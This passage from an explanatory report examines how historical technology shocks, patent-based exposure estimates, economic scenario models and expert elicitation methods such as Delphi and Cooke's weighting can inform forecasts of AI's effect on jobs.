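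The internet had a more visible effect on shops. The number of retail sales workers fell by 850,000 between 2013 and 2023, while total employment rose by more than 19 million. Over the same decade, the number of stockers and order fillers rose by about a million, and that of light-truck delivery drivers rose 29 percent. Deming and colleagues attribute much of this to online retailers, which have used AI to recommend products and manage stock since at least the mid-2010s.

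Computers left people with analysis, judgment and decisions, and jobs built on those tasks grew. AI can now do part of that work. Computers are therefore a good analogy for how AI affects work, but may not be a good one for whether people will have new work to move into.

### Chinese imports after 2000

The surge of Chinese imports was a change in trade, not a technology, but economists often cite it because it happened quickly and they have studied its effects on workers closely. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that the share of US spending on goods that went to Chinese products rose from 0.6 percent in 1991 to 4.6 percent in 2007, with the sharpest rise after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. They and two colleagues later estimated that the competition eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011.

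That is less than 2 percent of US employment, and Robert Feenstra and co-authors have argued that growing exports offset much of it. The damage was serious mainly because it was concentrated. Whole towns depended on furniture, clothing or toy factories, and when a factory closed, its former workers also stopped spending at local businesses. Most of these workers did not move away. Employment in the hardest-hit areas recovered after 2010, but many of the people who had lost their jobs did not recover. Autor and colleagues found that the growth came mainly from immigrants and from young people who had been below working age when the shock hit. Many of these new workers took low-paid service jobs.

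The mechanism differs from AI's because the American factories lost customers to other producers without gaining productivity that could have lowered their prices and saved some jobs. The comparison would fit better if new firms built around AI took business from established ones. AI's effects may also be less geographically concentrated, since office workers live in large cities with many employers. But having many employers nearby helps less if AI affects most office jobs at once.

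### Comparing the speeds

The shares above roughly show how fast each group of jobs declined. The manufacturing figures are US totals for those years, and Chinese imports caused only about a sixth of the manufacturing job losses.

| Group | Period | Share of US jobs (%) | Average decline in the share per year (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 1900–1945 | 41 to 16 | 2.1 |
| Farming | 1945–1970 | 16 to 4 | 5.4 |
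| Front- and back-office support | 1990–2024 | 7.8 to 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Manufacturing | 2000–2010 | 13.1 to 8.8 | 3.9 |
| Retail sales | 2013–2023 | 7.5 to 5.7 | 2.7 |

If careers last 45 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, about 2.2 percent of an occupation retires each year. An occupation can shrink at about that pace without many layoffs, as long as few young people join it. Employment in farming after 1945 and in manufacturing after 2000 fell faster, and many people had to leave mid-career.

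Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years implies a decline of about 13 percent a year, more than twice the fastest rate in the table, so none of these cases is a precedent for its speed. Such a decline is still possible, and entry-level jobs can disappear faster than others because employers only have to stop hiring.

The next table applies the four tests.

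| Case | Same mechanism as AI? | Speed and breadth | Outcome known? | New work that people did better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1760s–1850s | Largely, but for manual work | Slow; mainly textiles at first | Partly, with no national unemployment data | Yes, but often for other people |
| Farm mechanization | Partly | Slow until 1945; 41 percent of workers | Yes | Yes, often in cities |
| Factory electrification | Weakly | About 30 years; most factories | Blurred by the Depression | Yes |
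| Computers and the internet | Closest | Decades; most offices | Yes, so far | Yes, in work that AI can now partly do |
| Chinese imports | No | Fast; under 2 percent of jobs | Yes, though the total is disputed | Yes, but often for newcomers |

None of the cases passes every test. The last column matters most for total employment, and the answer there is yes in every case. Quartz reports an estimate by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that about half of employment growth between 1980 and 2015 came in occupations whose titles or tasks had changed. We therefore have good evidence that new work has replaced old work, but no case that shows what happens when it doesn't. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that the creation of new tasks had weakened over the past three decades, while automation displaced workers faster. If so, the replacement of old work by new was already weakening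 before generative AI.

### Occupational change since 1880

Deming and colleagues put all these changes on one scale. They sorted American jobs into 20 occupation groups and added up how much each group's share of employment had changed over a decade, ignoring whether it had risen or fallen. They call the total churn:

churn = sum over all groups of |share at the end − share at the start|.

Suppose farming falls from 40 to 36 percent of jobs, while factory work rises from 40 to 42 percent and office work from 20 to 22 percent. Churn is 4 + 2 + 2, or 8 percentage points. At least half that share, 4 percent of workers, would have to be in a different group.

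Churn was highest between 1940 and 1970, when farming's share of jobs fell by more than 13 points and transportation's share fell from 15 to 8 percent as railroads declined. The period from 1990 to 2017 had the least churn since 1880. *False Alarmism* (2017), a report by ITIF, a think tank that favors faster technological change, used a separate count going back to 1850 and also found churn at a historic low.

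Churn from 2010 to 2019 was lower than in almost any decade since the 1880s, but when the period is extended through the pandemic to 2022, churn is higher than in any period since the 1970s. Some of the increase arises because shares have more time to change over a longer period. Deming and colleagues leave open whether the increase will last.

Churn measures changes in the mix of jobs, not in their number. If every occupation lost a tenth of its workers, the shares would stay the same and churn would be zero. High churn can also accompany full employment, as it did for most of 1940 to 1970. A forecaster can use the series to judge how much change the labor market has absorbed before, but not to estimate how many people AI will put out of work.

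### The first years after ChatGPT

Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale, a nonpartisan policy research center, used a similar measure to test whether AI was already changing the mix of jobs faster than computers and the internet had. They compared the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with similar periods after each of those was introduced. They report in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* that the mix changed only marginally faster this time, and that the faster change began before ChatGPT came out. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI were steady, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not rise.

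The Budget Lab repeats the analysis regularly. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the October 14, 2026 update again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, and that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the arrival of AI.

These results are good evidence against mass displacement by late 2026. They are much weaker evidence against smaller effects, as Gimbel and colleagues acknowledge. The 11 percent fall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers in exposed occupations would equal only about half a percentage point of total employment, even if half of all young workers held such jobs. By comparison, sales occupations' share of employment fell 1.7 points between 2012 and 2022. The national occupational mix could therefore look normal while the market for young workers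 in exposed jobs got much worse.

We also can't infer much about later years from a normal start. In 1990, nine years after the IBM personal computer came out, front-office workers still held 5.8 percent of American jobs. Someone who had checked the mix of jobs 33 months after the computer's release would have found little sign that this share would fall by more than half. If AI follows the same path as the computer, its first four years are not informative about 2035, and if it follows a different path, the computer's early years were the wrong comparison.

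### Will AI spread as earlier technologies did?

David Deming, a Harvard economist and co-author of the churn study, expects AI to spread slowly. In *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past*, an article in his newsletter Forked Lightning, he dates the invention of generative AI to between 2014 and 2017 and suggests that adoption could take another four decades. He cites Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, who studied 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted technologies an average of about 45 years after their invention. He also notes that the lag has shortened over time, so the average is a poor guide to the newest technology.

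Robusto reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He measures the time from a technology's main breakthrough to its widespread adoption, and gets about 70 years for the steam engine, 30 for electricity, 12 for the internet and 5 for generative AI, which he also dates from 2017. He and Deming disagree because they measure adoption differently. Deming's 40 years for electricity end when it supplied about half of the power used in factories. Robusto cites a survey in which more than 70 percent of businesses regularly used generative AI in at least one function by July 2024, a standard that a steam-powered factory could have met for electricity by using electric lamps in its office.

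The starting date matters just as much. The lag for electricity is 90 years if we count from Michael Faraday's discovery of how to generate it, 40 from Edison's light bulb and 30 from the electric motor of 1886. Because forecasters can get very different lags by choosing different dates, an argument from past lags should state the start and end dates and what counts as adoption.

People have taken up generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet, according to research cited in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026). In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), the technology historian Lee Vinsel calls the way people are adopting it ordinary, even boring. It is harder to tell how quickly firms will reorganize their work around AI, as factory owners did around electric motors. Gimbel and colleagues list obstacles such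 as privacy, legal liability, poor data and regulation, and found little correlation between the jobs AI could help with and those in which people used Anthropic's chatbot Claude. But they also found that 77 percent of the tasks businesses ran through Claude's programming interface were for automation, compared with about half of chatbot use. They expect the larger risk to jobs to come from firms that redesign whole workflows.

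*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known argument for gradual change. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the economy through people and organizations that took time to adapt. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and changing how people work. Progress in the laboratory can be very fast while work changes slowly.

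Narayanan has supported this with figures from OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman. In remarks published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, Narayanan noted that less than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and less than 7 percent of paying users had used its more capable reasoning models on a given day. Altman cited the figures in August 2025 to show how quickly use was growing. Days after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model for the user, the shares had reached 7 and 24 percent. Redesigning a product can remove some delays in adoption, though others come from habits that take years to change.

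The main challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which in turn develop better ones. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that this would utterly transform the economy. In the O'Reilly remarks, Narayanan said he did not expect it to be an exception to slow diffusion. By July 2026 his position was more conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, because deployment depends on more than capability.

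That argument is strong over a few years, because better AI does not by itself change liability law or lead a hospital to reorganize. The argument is weaker if AI can also do the work of reorganizing, for example by connecting old software systems or rewriting a firm's procedures. New firms have no old procedures to replace, so competition from them could also shorten the delay.

Robusto, like others who would leave AI out of the class of earlier technologies, argues that AI may learn the new jobs it creates, whereas railroads and electricity created occupations that lasted for decades. He applies this argument, which does not depend on speed, to a 2023 McKinsey forecast in which new work offsets the tasks lost to automation. If AI can do much of that new work too, the forecast of job growth is too high, though he doesn't estimate by how much.

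theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, a post by a pseudonymous blogger, reduces the whole dispute to whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, only better. If it will, the post argues, it is almost true by definition that no jobs will remain. It suggests that developers can automate any task by paying people to record themselves doing it and training on the recordings.

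The conclusion does not quite follow. If computing power is scarce, its owners will use it where it earns the most, and employers could still hire people for the rest. But AI would limit their pay. If an AI can do an hour of someone's work for $2, few employers will pay a person much more for the same result, and many people would stop working rather than accept that wage. Total employment could then fall a lot without AI taking every job.

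Economists who expect people to keep their jobs also dispute the premise. In their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*, as described in the Chicago Booth Review, Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that most jobs, like the radiologist's, are bundles of tasks that one person has to do together. Unger and Narayanan (2026) add in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that developers could build AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and that too much research now aims at replacement. This is a reason to think the outcome is still open, but it doesn't help a forecaster predict what developers will choose.

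The two sides are partly forecasting for different dates. A forecast for 2035 depends mostly on how fast firms reorganize, and the earlier technologies provide some evidence about that. By 2060, the main question is whether people will still be better than AI at enough new work, and slow adoption would only delay the effect on employment.

Deming and colleagues suggest watching for rapid productivity growth after a slow start in industries exposed to AI, and for large, steady declines in exposed occupations. Both sides would expect these signs if AI proves important, so they would not settle the argument. A more useful sign would be whether occupations that AI creates keep growing once AI systems can do their main tasks. Autor and colleagues used census records of new job titles to trace how technology created work between 1940 and 2018. The same method could test Robusto's claim, but only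 some years after the new jobs appear.

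## Projecting AI's effect from the measured effects of earlier technologies

Economists can use numbers to compare AI with an earlier technology such as electricity or the computer, rather than only judging how similar the two episodes are as a whole. They score how exposed each occupation was to the earlier technology, estimate how employment changed with exposure, and apply that estimate to each occupation's score for AI exposure. For example, if occupations lost 5 percent of their jobs for every 10 points of exposure to computers, an occupation that scores 40 for AI would lose about 20 percent.

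This method uses data on hundreds of occupations, including many that are rarely used as examples, so it depends less on famous cases like bank tellers. But it assumes that AI will affect jobs as earlier machines did.

### Matching patents to tasks

In *Technology and Labor Markets* (2025), Schmidt, Seegmiller, Huben Liu and Dimitris Papanikolaou assembled the longest record of this kind, covering American jobs from 1850 to 2020. Their model comes from an earlier paper that Menaka Hampole wrote with three of the four. They worked in five steps.

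1. They had a language model summarize about 12 million patents from 1836 to 2024.
2. They had another language model, which could search the web, list the tasks of every census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010. The government's first dictionary of occupations dates from 1939, so earlier decades have no official list. The model returned about 14 tasks per occupation.
3. They turned each summary and each task into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and measured how close every patent was to every task. A patent and a task counted as a match if they were among the closest 5 percent of pairs.
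4. They defined a task's exposure as the share of a period's new patents that matched it. For each occupation they calculated average exposure across its tasks and concentration, which is the variance of exposure across those tasks.
5. They compared these two measures with the occupation's employment growth over the same 10 or 20 years.

The matches look sensible. Patents for automatic telephone exchanges match the work of telephone operators, and a patent for managing financial accounts matches the work of accountants. But a match doesn't always mean that a machine replaced anyone. For example, a calculating machine matched the accountant's task of preparing financial statements, but it may have made accountants more useful.

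Concentration matters because workers can change how they spend their time. Imagine that machines take over a tenth of every task in one occupation, and all of one task out of ten in another. Average exposure is the same, but workers who lose one whole task can put their time into the other nine. The estimated equation is

employment growth = *β* × average exposure + *γ* × concentration + an effect for the decade + other controls.

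The model predicts that *γ* is positive. It allows *β* to have either sign, because a machine that replaces some labor also makes the occupation's output cheaper.

### The estimates and a worked example

Occupations with one standard deviation more average exposure grew 11 to 13 percentage points less over the next decade and 21 to 24 points less over 20 years. Occupations with one standard deviation more concentration grew 6 to 7 points more over the decade.

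Inventors might target occupations that are already short of workers, in which case exposure would partly reflect the state of the labor market. Schmidt and colleagues checked this by predicting each decade's patents from earlier breakthroughs in other fields, such as advances in information storage that later helped computing, and the estimates barely changed.

Take an occupation with two standard deviations more exposure than average and one more of concentration. Using the middle of each range, its growth over a decade is lower by

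2 × 12 − 6.5 = 17.5 points.

The published coefficients give a gap in growth of 16 to 20 points over the decade, depending on the controls. Because the researchers measured growth in logarithms, a gap of 17.5 points means the occupation ends the decade about 16 percent smaller than an otherwise similar occupation with average scores.

Two other results reduce confidence in that figure. When Schmidt and colleagues used data from 1910 onward and controlled for broad differences between sectors, the coefficients fell to about −8 and +4.6, which cuts the example to 11 points. When they left out concentration, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered growth by only 6 to 7 points. Occupations with high exposure usually also have high concentration, so a forecaster who knows only average exposure should use this smaller number.

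The estimate is also a poor guide to any single occupation. Ten-year growth has a standard deviation of about 75 points across occupations, and the two exposure measures explain only about 2 percent of the variation. Small occupations and changes in census categories probably account for some of the rest. A forecaster who projects growth 17.5 points lower for paralegals, for example, should still expect to miss by several times that amount.

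Averages over large groups are more reliable, because much of the noise cancels out. Between 1910 and 2020, employment in the most educated fifth of occupations grew 3.1 points a year faster than in the least educated fifth, and exposure to technology accounts for about a third of the gap.

### Relative growth and total employment

The equation compares occupations within the same decade. Anything that raises or lowers employment in all of them goes into the decade effect, which does not separate technology from wars, population growth or recessions. Economists call this the missing intercept problem. The table shows how the example occupation would fare under three assumptions about the average occupation.

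| Average occupation over the decade (%) | Occupation in the example (%) |
|---|---|
| +10 | −8 |
| 0 | −16 |
| −30 | −41 |

The patent data fit all three rows equally well, so the estimate doesn't help determine whether AI will cause mass unemployment. When Schmidt and colleagues presented the paper, the economist Adrien Auclert suggested adding assumptions about how many people would work at a given wage, which would produce a total. Papanikolaou replied that any particular assumption would be hard to justify.

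The data do show one way that technology creates jobs. In industries where relevant patenting accelerated by one standard deviation more, employment grew 8 to 11 points faster over a decade, across all the industry's occupations. This is also a relative estimate, here comparing industries. In a comment on Schmidt and colleagues, Christina Patterson pointed out that the effect may come from different inventions than the ones that replaced workers. For example, better long-distance lines increased demand for telephone service whether or not a city had automatic switching.

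Workers in a shrinking occupation also do not necessarily lose work in proportion to its decline. William Kerr, another commentator, cited a study of Swedish workers whose occupations shrank by at least a quarter between 1986 and 2013. Over that period, they worked 2.1 percent less than similar workers in other occupations and earned about 5 percent less.

### Applying the estimates to AI

Schmidt and colleagues did not simply multiply AI exposure scores by their historical coefficients. They used the coefficients to set one parameter of their model, how easily machines substitute for people within a task, and then simulated the next decade. They had to add three main assumptions:

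- AI can do any cognitive task that takes less than a year to learn, and tasks that take one to five years get half weight. This covers about a third of all tasks.
- AI gets cheaper by 14 percent a year, as computers did from 1984 to 2015.
- AI also leads to new products, at a rate that depends on each industry's AI patents.

They then replaced the first assumption with the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. The table shows the projected difference in annual growth. Mid-wage jobs are those in production, transportation and construction.

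| Comparison | Tasks that are quick to learn (% a year) | Eloundou scores (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Most educated occupations against least educated | −0.65 | −1.21 |
| Managers against mid-wage jobs | −0.59 | −1.05 |
| Sales workers and professionals against mid-wage jobs | −0.29 | −0.82 |
| Clerks and technicians against mid-wage jobs | −0.85 | −1.12 |
| Occupations with the most women against those with the fewest | −0.53 | −0.56 |

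The projected effect reverses the pattern of the past century, when technology favored educated workers and occupations with many women. At a conference discussion of the paper, Michèle Tertilt doubted the result for women because teaching, nursing and childcare seem hard to automate. Papanikolaou said the result comes from the many women in clerical and administrative work.

The projected changes are small. A gap of 0.85 percent a year adds up to about 8 percent in a decade. Their size largely reflects the assumption that AI will get cheaper at the rate computers did, so it is not evidence that AI will be a mild shock.

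### Webb's transfer from robots and software

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2019), Michael Webb used patents to forecast AI's effects. He measured how much the text of patents overlapped with descriptions of job tasks, starting with industrial robots and software. Employment and wages had fallen over the relevant years in occupations that scored high for either technology. He then used the parameters estimated from those two cases to predict the effects of AI.

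In an earlier version of the paper, Webb found that robots most affected low-wage jobs and software most affected middle-wage jobs, while AI patents suggested that AI would most affect high-wage jobs. Researchers at the Brookings Institution adopted the scores that year in *What jobs are affected by AI*, explaining that economists had had little time to learn how businesses would use AI. Kearns (2019), in *Watch Out Finance, Business, Tech Workers. Artificial Intelligence Is Coming*, reported their conclusion that AI would hurt higher-skill occupations as robots and software had hurt other occupations.

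Webb deserves credit for looking at high-wage office work three years before ChatGPT. The forecast is weakest on the size of the effect, because it is based on machines that did different work for different people. Acemoglu and Restrepo, for example, found that one more robot per thousand US workers lowers the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. To apply this estimate to AI, a forecaster would have to decide how much AI equals one robot. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, warned against false analogies, noting that a robot can work in only one factory at a time, while many firms can use the same AI model at once.

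### Have exposure scores predicted job changes since 2022?

A forecast based on exposure also needs a score that identifies the right occupations, but existing scores differ on which occupations those are. Webb's score has a correlation of only 0.31 with one by Edward Felten and colleagues that draws on AI benchmarks. Schaal scored 19,000 tasks on traits such as how much training data exists and how much people's ability varies. His index has a correlation of 0.72 with that of Eloundou and colleagues but no positive relationship with scores that predate large language models.

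Newer scores predict where people use AI. Schaal reports that a study of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot found correlations above 0.7 between actual use and the Eloundou scores. But this tests only whether the scores predict adoption, and an occupation can use AI heavily without losing jobs.

So far, high scores have gone with weak entry-level hiring but have been poor predictors of an occupation's total employment. The gap among young workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll data fits the scores, though part of it may be due to education. Schaal describes two other results that point the same way. Firms that adopted AI cut early-career hiring by 22 percent from 2023, and freelancers in the most affected occupations on the platform Upwork lost 2 percent of their orders and 5 percent of their pay after ChatGPT came out. But older workers in exposed occupations show no comparable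 loss, and the Yale researchers found no shift away from exposed jobs overall.

If exposure scores follow a bell curve, the most exposed fifth of occupations averages about 2.8 standard deviations more exposure than the least exposed fifth. At the patent estimates' 6 to 7 points per standard deviation, the expected gap between the two groups is about 18 points over a decade, or 6 to 7 points by mid-2026 if it opens at a steady rate. The actual gap among workers aged 22 to 25 was already about 18 points.

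The historical pattern by age does not match AI's either. Schmidt and colleagues found that workers already aged 46 to 65 lost at least as much ground in exposed occupations as new entrants did, probably because new machines made their skills obsolete. With AI, young workers have lost ground while older workers have not. This is a crude test, because a standard deviation of patent exposure is not equivalent to a standard deviation of AI exposure and less than four years have passed. But a forecaster who applied the historical estimate in 2022 would have been wrong about both how fast employment would change and which workers would be affected.

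### Does the past response hold for AI?

Employment's response to new technology has changed over time. Schmidt and colleagues found effects close to zero between 1880 and 1920, and unusually large ones between 1910 and 1940. They suggest several reasons for the weak early results, including mass immigration, inventions that helped workers more than they replaced them, and unreliable census categories.

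The most relevant change for AI is in how technology affected cognitive work. Occupations whose cognitive tasks were more exposed to new technology gained employment from 1910 to 1970 but lost it from 1960 to 2020. The likely reason is that earlier machines helped people who worked with information, while computers began to do some of that work themselves. An economist in 1970 who applied the past response to computers would therefore have predicted more jobs for clerks, when computers instead went on to replace them.

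There is also less evidence on cognitive work, because most of the two centuries of data are about manual work. NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* (2026), a summary of the patent study, puts the cognitive share of task-related patents at roughly 8 percent in 1850 and 36 percent in 2010. Exposure of manual tasks was associated with job losses in every period the researchers tested after 1910. Applying that result to AI requires assuming that AI will affect office work as earlier machines affected physical work.

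The exposure measure also leaves out the speed of technological change. It is a share of patents, so twice as many inventions with the same mix would have given every occupation the same score. The measured effects also reflect how quickly firms adopted past inventions. John Haltiwanger, another economist at the discussion, gave the example of the barcode, which was patented in 1952 but took decades to change retail work. In the patent data, the effects of a decade's inventions keep growing for about 50 years. If firms adopt AI much faster, the same total effect could arrive within a decade.

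AI's effects may also extend beyond the tasks it seems to threaten now. Kerr agreed that AI by itself would mostly affect well-paid jobs, but wrote that "all bets are off" if it develops together with robots. He also gave examples of effects that comparing tasks would miss. Coal miners lose work because of solar panels and batteries, which do none of a miner's tasks. Someone thinking about smartphones in the mid-2000s might have listed payments and navigation but would probably have missed ride-hailing.

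Anton Korinek, an economist at Anthropic, predicts that if companies succeed in building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, "we are not looking at another Industrial Revolution" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2026). He thinks labor might become optional for the economy. If it does, estimates from two centuries in which people always had other work to do will not apply.

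Patterson questioned the more reassuring coefficient, the positive effect of concentration, which seems to mean that workers move to their remaining tasks. The language model tends to list 10 to 15 tasks for every occupation, however simple. When she asked one about telephone operators, it listed 12, many of them fragments of connecting calls. An invention that eliminated only that activity would match many of the listed tasks, so its effect would look widespread. Concentration might then be high mainly when machines affect minor tasks, and those jobs would have survived because their core was safe. Jobs whose core AI takes over would not have that protection.

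Schmidt replied that important activities probably appear more often in the lists, which gives them more weight. Papanikolaou added that a separate study using official importance weights had produced similar results. This helps defend the estimates, but it does not settle why concentration protects jobs. Whether concentration would also protect jobs from AI depends on the reason.

### Scenarios that state each assumption separately

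Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, break the question into several inputs instead of relying on a single past response. They give each input a low, middle and high value and calculate the results for the US economy at the start of 2030. They attach no probabilities to the three scenarios. Anthropic, which sells AI, published the paper through its research institute.

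The model has two groups of occupations. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) employ 62 percent of workers. AI affects only this group, and the workers it displaces have to look for jobs, mostly in the other group. The last row of results below is derived from the paper's unemployment rates.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
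| Share of tasks AI can do (%) | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Share of that work actually done with AI (%) | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Productivity gain on that work (%) | 35 | 57 | 123 |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers (%) | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| New tasks for people per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI (%) | +1.6 | +8.3 | +32.4 |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 (%) | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |
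| Unemployment among cognitive workers (%) | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| Unemployment among all workers (%) | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Total employment compared with no AI (%) | −0.1 | −0.8 | −8.4 |

Without AI, unemployment would be 3.8 percent. The scenarios range from unemployment a tenth of a point above that to nearly one in five cognitive workers without a job. When the researchers ran the model on survey answers from US adults, the median result was close to the substantial scenario.

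In the substantial scenario, AI does 30 percent × 40 percent, or 12 percent, of the tasks that people used to do. Three-quarters of that, or 9 percent of all tasks, replaces workers. One new task for every four automated brings back 2.25 percent, so people lose a net 6.75 percent. Out of an original 100 parts of work, cognitive work shrinks from 62.4 to 55.65 and other work stays at 37.6. If everyone still has a job, the workforce spreads over the remaining 93.25 parts, and the cognitive share falls from 62.4 to 59.7 percent. That 4.4 percent drop is close to the table's 3.9 percent, which leaves out what AI had already done by mid-2026.

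Much of the result depends on the assumption "if everyone still has a job." In this model, other occupations always need more people eventually, and unemployment rises only because moving takes time and wages adjust slowly. Several inputs also come from historical data. The modest scenario assumes half a new task per automated task, which matches what Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated for 1987 to 2017, and its figure for how easily people change occupation comes from US job-seekers in 2010–19. Readers can see and change each of these numbers in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model.

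Unemployment in the extreme scenario depends heavily on how quickly employers cut pay in cognitive jobs. Korinek and colleagues assume that half the gap between the current wage and the one that would employ everybody closes each year. They acknowledge that economists do not agree on the right value, and they report what happens with others:

| Speed of wage adjustment | Cognitive wage compared with no AI (%) | Unemployment among cognitive workers (%) |
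|---|---|---|
| Immediate | −42.2 | 2.6 |
| Half the gap closes in a year | −11.5 | 17.9 |
| Half the gap closes in about seven years | +2.8 | 24.0 |

The same AI could cause hardly any unemployment but a collapse in pay, or very high unemployment but stable pay for those who keep their jobs. A forecast of only the number of jobs would leave out the effect on pay.

The model also keeps everyone in the labor force, so it cannot show participation falling. It leaves out robots, which would threaten the occupations that absorb displaced workers, and the drop in spending by unemployed people. Both omissions make the extreme scenario milder than it might be. But that scenario requires GDP to be growing 15 percent a year by 2030 and cognitive employment to fall by nearly 7 percent a year, faster than farming's share of jobs fell after 1945.

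The three scenarios barely differ before 2028, so the small effects on total employment in 2026 are consistent with all of them. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities, adoption and productivity gains are rising. Anthropic's economists cautioned that a separate economic shock could hide the early signs.

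## How expert forecasts are elicited, and how accurate they have been

Korinek and colleagues left readers to judge how likely each of their scenarios is. A forecaster who wants a probability usually has to ask experts, and doing so under a set protocol is called expert elicitation. The main protocols are the Delphi method, Cooke's method and forecasting tournaments. They differ in how they combine answers into one forecast and in whether anyone checks how accurate the experts usually are.

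### Delphi rounds

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. It lets experts learn from each other without meeting, because people in meetings tend to follow whoever is most senior or talks the most.

1. An administrator sends every expert the same questions, such as "By what percentage will employment of paralegals change between 2025 and 2035?"
2. The experts answer alone and give brief reasons.
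3. The administrator sends everyone a summary, typically the median answer, the range that covers the middle half of the answers, and the reasons, without names.
4. The experts revise their answers or keep them.
5. The administrator repeats the last two steps until the answers stop moving much, often after two to four rounds, and reports the final median.

Agreement alone does not make a forecast more accurate. Suppose five experts answer −30, −10, −5, 0 and +5 percent, and in the next round everyone moves halfway to the median. The range halves, from 35 points to 17.5, but the median is still −5. Delphi improves a forecast only if people revise their answers because they have learned something, and if those who know least revise the most. The Delphi panel that Nikolopoulos and colleagues tested beat unaided judgment, but its members seem to have been better forecasters to begin with.

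### Cooke's method: weights from questions with known answers

Delphi gives every expert equal weight. In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing the experts first and giving more weight to those who do well. Analysts have since used his method, also called the Classical Model, to assess nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets.

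1. The analyst writes seed questions from the experts' field, usually about ten. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them.
2. For each seed question and each question of interest, every expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true answer 90 percent of the time. These numbers divide the scale into four bands, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers.
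3. The analyst scores the expert's statistical accuracy. If *N* is the number of seed questions, *s* the share of true answers that fell in a band and *p* the share that should have, the analyst adds up *s* × ln(*s* / *p*) over the four bands and multiplies by 2*N*. A chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom converts the result into the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
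4. The analyst scores informativeness by adding up *p* × ln(*p* / *r*), where *r* is the share of the scale that each band covers. Narrower ranges score higher.
5. The product of the two scores sets the expert's weight. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.
6. The forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities.

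Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions on a scale from 0 to 100, giving a median and a range for each. To keep the arithmetic simple, every median is 50, and equal numbers of true answers fall above and below each expert's ranges. The experts differ only in how wide their ranges are.

| Expert | Range | True answers outside it | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight (%) |
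|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20–80 | 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.187 | 76 |
| B | 30–70 | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.056 | 23 |
| C | 40–60 | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 1 |

Suppose the analyst asks for the chance that employment in some occupation will fall by more than 20 percent by 2035, and the experts say 10, 20 and 70 percent. The plain average is 33 percent, but the weighted average is 13 percent. Expert C is the most confident that employment will fall that much but has almost no influence on the weighted average, because C was overconfident earlier.

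### Does performance weighting improve forecasts?

Experts' confidence is often misplaced. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions. For about three-quarters of the experts, a statistical test would reject the hypothesis that they were calibrated.

Some experts are also consistently better than others. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the panel's real average accuracy was higher than that of 95 percent of its shuffled versions. Only two or three such studies would be expected if the differences between experts were just luck.

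Testing whether the weights improve forecasts is harder, because analysts mostly use expert judgment where they cannot observe the outcome. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore calculated weights from 80 percent of the seed questions, used them to combine the experts' answers to the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. The weighted combination scored higher than an equally weighted one in 26 of 33 studies. If the two were equally good, a count that high or higher would have a probability of about 0.001. Cooke and colleagues later updated the count to 42 of 49.

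Those scores multiply statistical accuracy by informativeness, and the weighted combinations scored higher only because they were more informative. On the held-back questions, they gave narrower ranges than equal weights did, but their statistical accuracy averaged 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. Someone who mainly worries about overconfident forecasts of AI's effect on jobs could reasonably prefer equal weights.

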